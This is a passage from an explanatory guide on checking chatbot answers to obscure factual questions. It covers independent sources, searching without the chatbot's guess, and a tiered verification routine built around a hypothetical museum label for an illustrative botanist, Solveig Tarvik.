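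The check that takes the most effort is finding the fact yourself in a reference work, an official site or an archive. The search works better without the chatbot's answer in it. Searching for "Solveig Tarvik botanist born" will bring up any recorded date, while "Solveig Tarvik 14 April 1891" favours pages that happen to match the chatbot's guess.

Two sources are better than one only if they are independent, and on the web they often aren't. Huang observes that several retrieved passages may derive from one article. For decades, many reference books gave the wrong birthday for Louis Armstrong. The baptismal record that corrected it was valuable because it didn't depend on what Armstrong had told people. Agreement from another company's chatbot is also weak evidence, since models from different companies probably share many gaps. For British public services, the ODI recommends authoritative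 sources such as gov.uk. Checking such sources also helps with outdated answers, which repeating the question misses.

Access to sources doesn't guarantee a right answer when the evidence needs interpretation. In the medical trial, the people who saw no uncertainty display opened links on more than half of the questions and were still wrong on a third. They would have been wrong on half if they had accepted every answer from the chatbot, so their own judgement and checking helped, but not enough. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. A birth date is easier to verify than a medical claim because the user only has to check whether a page gives it.

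If a search finds no page that gives the chatbot's date, that is a warning, because the date may not have been in the model's training text either. Users can easily mistake an empty search for a mere failure to disprove the answer.

### A routine for one obscure question

Suppose a small museum is preparing a display of lichens and asks a chatbot when and where Solveig Tarvik was born. It gets the answer "14 April 1891, in Bergen". How far to go depends on what an error would cost:

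1. **To satisfy curiosity, spend ten seconds.** Tarvik has no Wikipedia article, and few pages could state her birthday. Keep "Norwegian, probably born in the late nineteenth century" and forget the rest.
2. **Before mentioning it to a visitor, spend two minutes.** Ask again in a fresh conversation, then ask about the invented Ragnfrid Tveitmark. Say the second answer for Tarvik is "3 September 1889, in Bergen", and Tveitmark comes from Bergen as well. The dates disagree, so discard both. The towns agree, but the model gives the same town to someone who never existed.
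3. **Before printing it on a label, spend ten minutes.** Switch on web search, ask for a page that gives her date of birth, and open it. If it lists her papers but has no birthday, the label can't have one either. Then search without the chatbot.
4. **Before it goes into a catalogue that others will cite, ask someone who holds the records.** That could be the herbarium with her specimens or a regional archive. It may take weeks.

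If the two dates in step 2 had matched, the match would have helped the museum very little. With the repetition rates in the worked example, agreement would raise the chance that a guessed day is right from 1 in 365 to about 1 in 260. Her real birthday is in a parish newsletter from Vardø that nobody has put online, and anyone who follows the name Bergen will search the wrong end of Norway. Until an archivist finds the newsletter, the label can give the decade in which she published.
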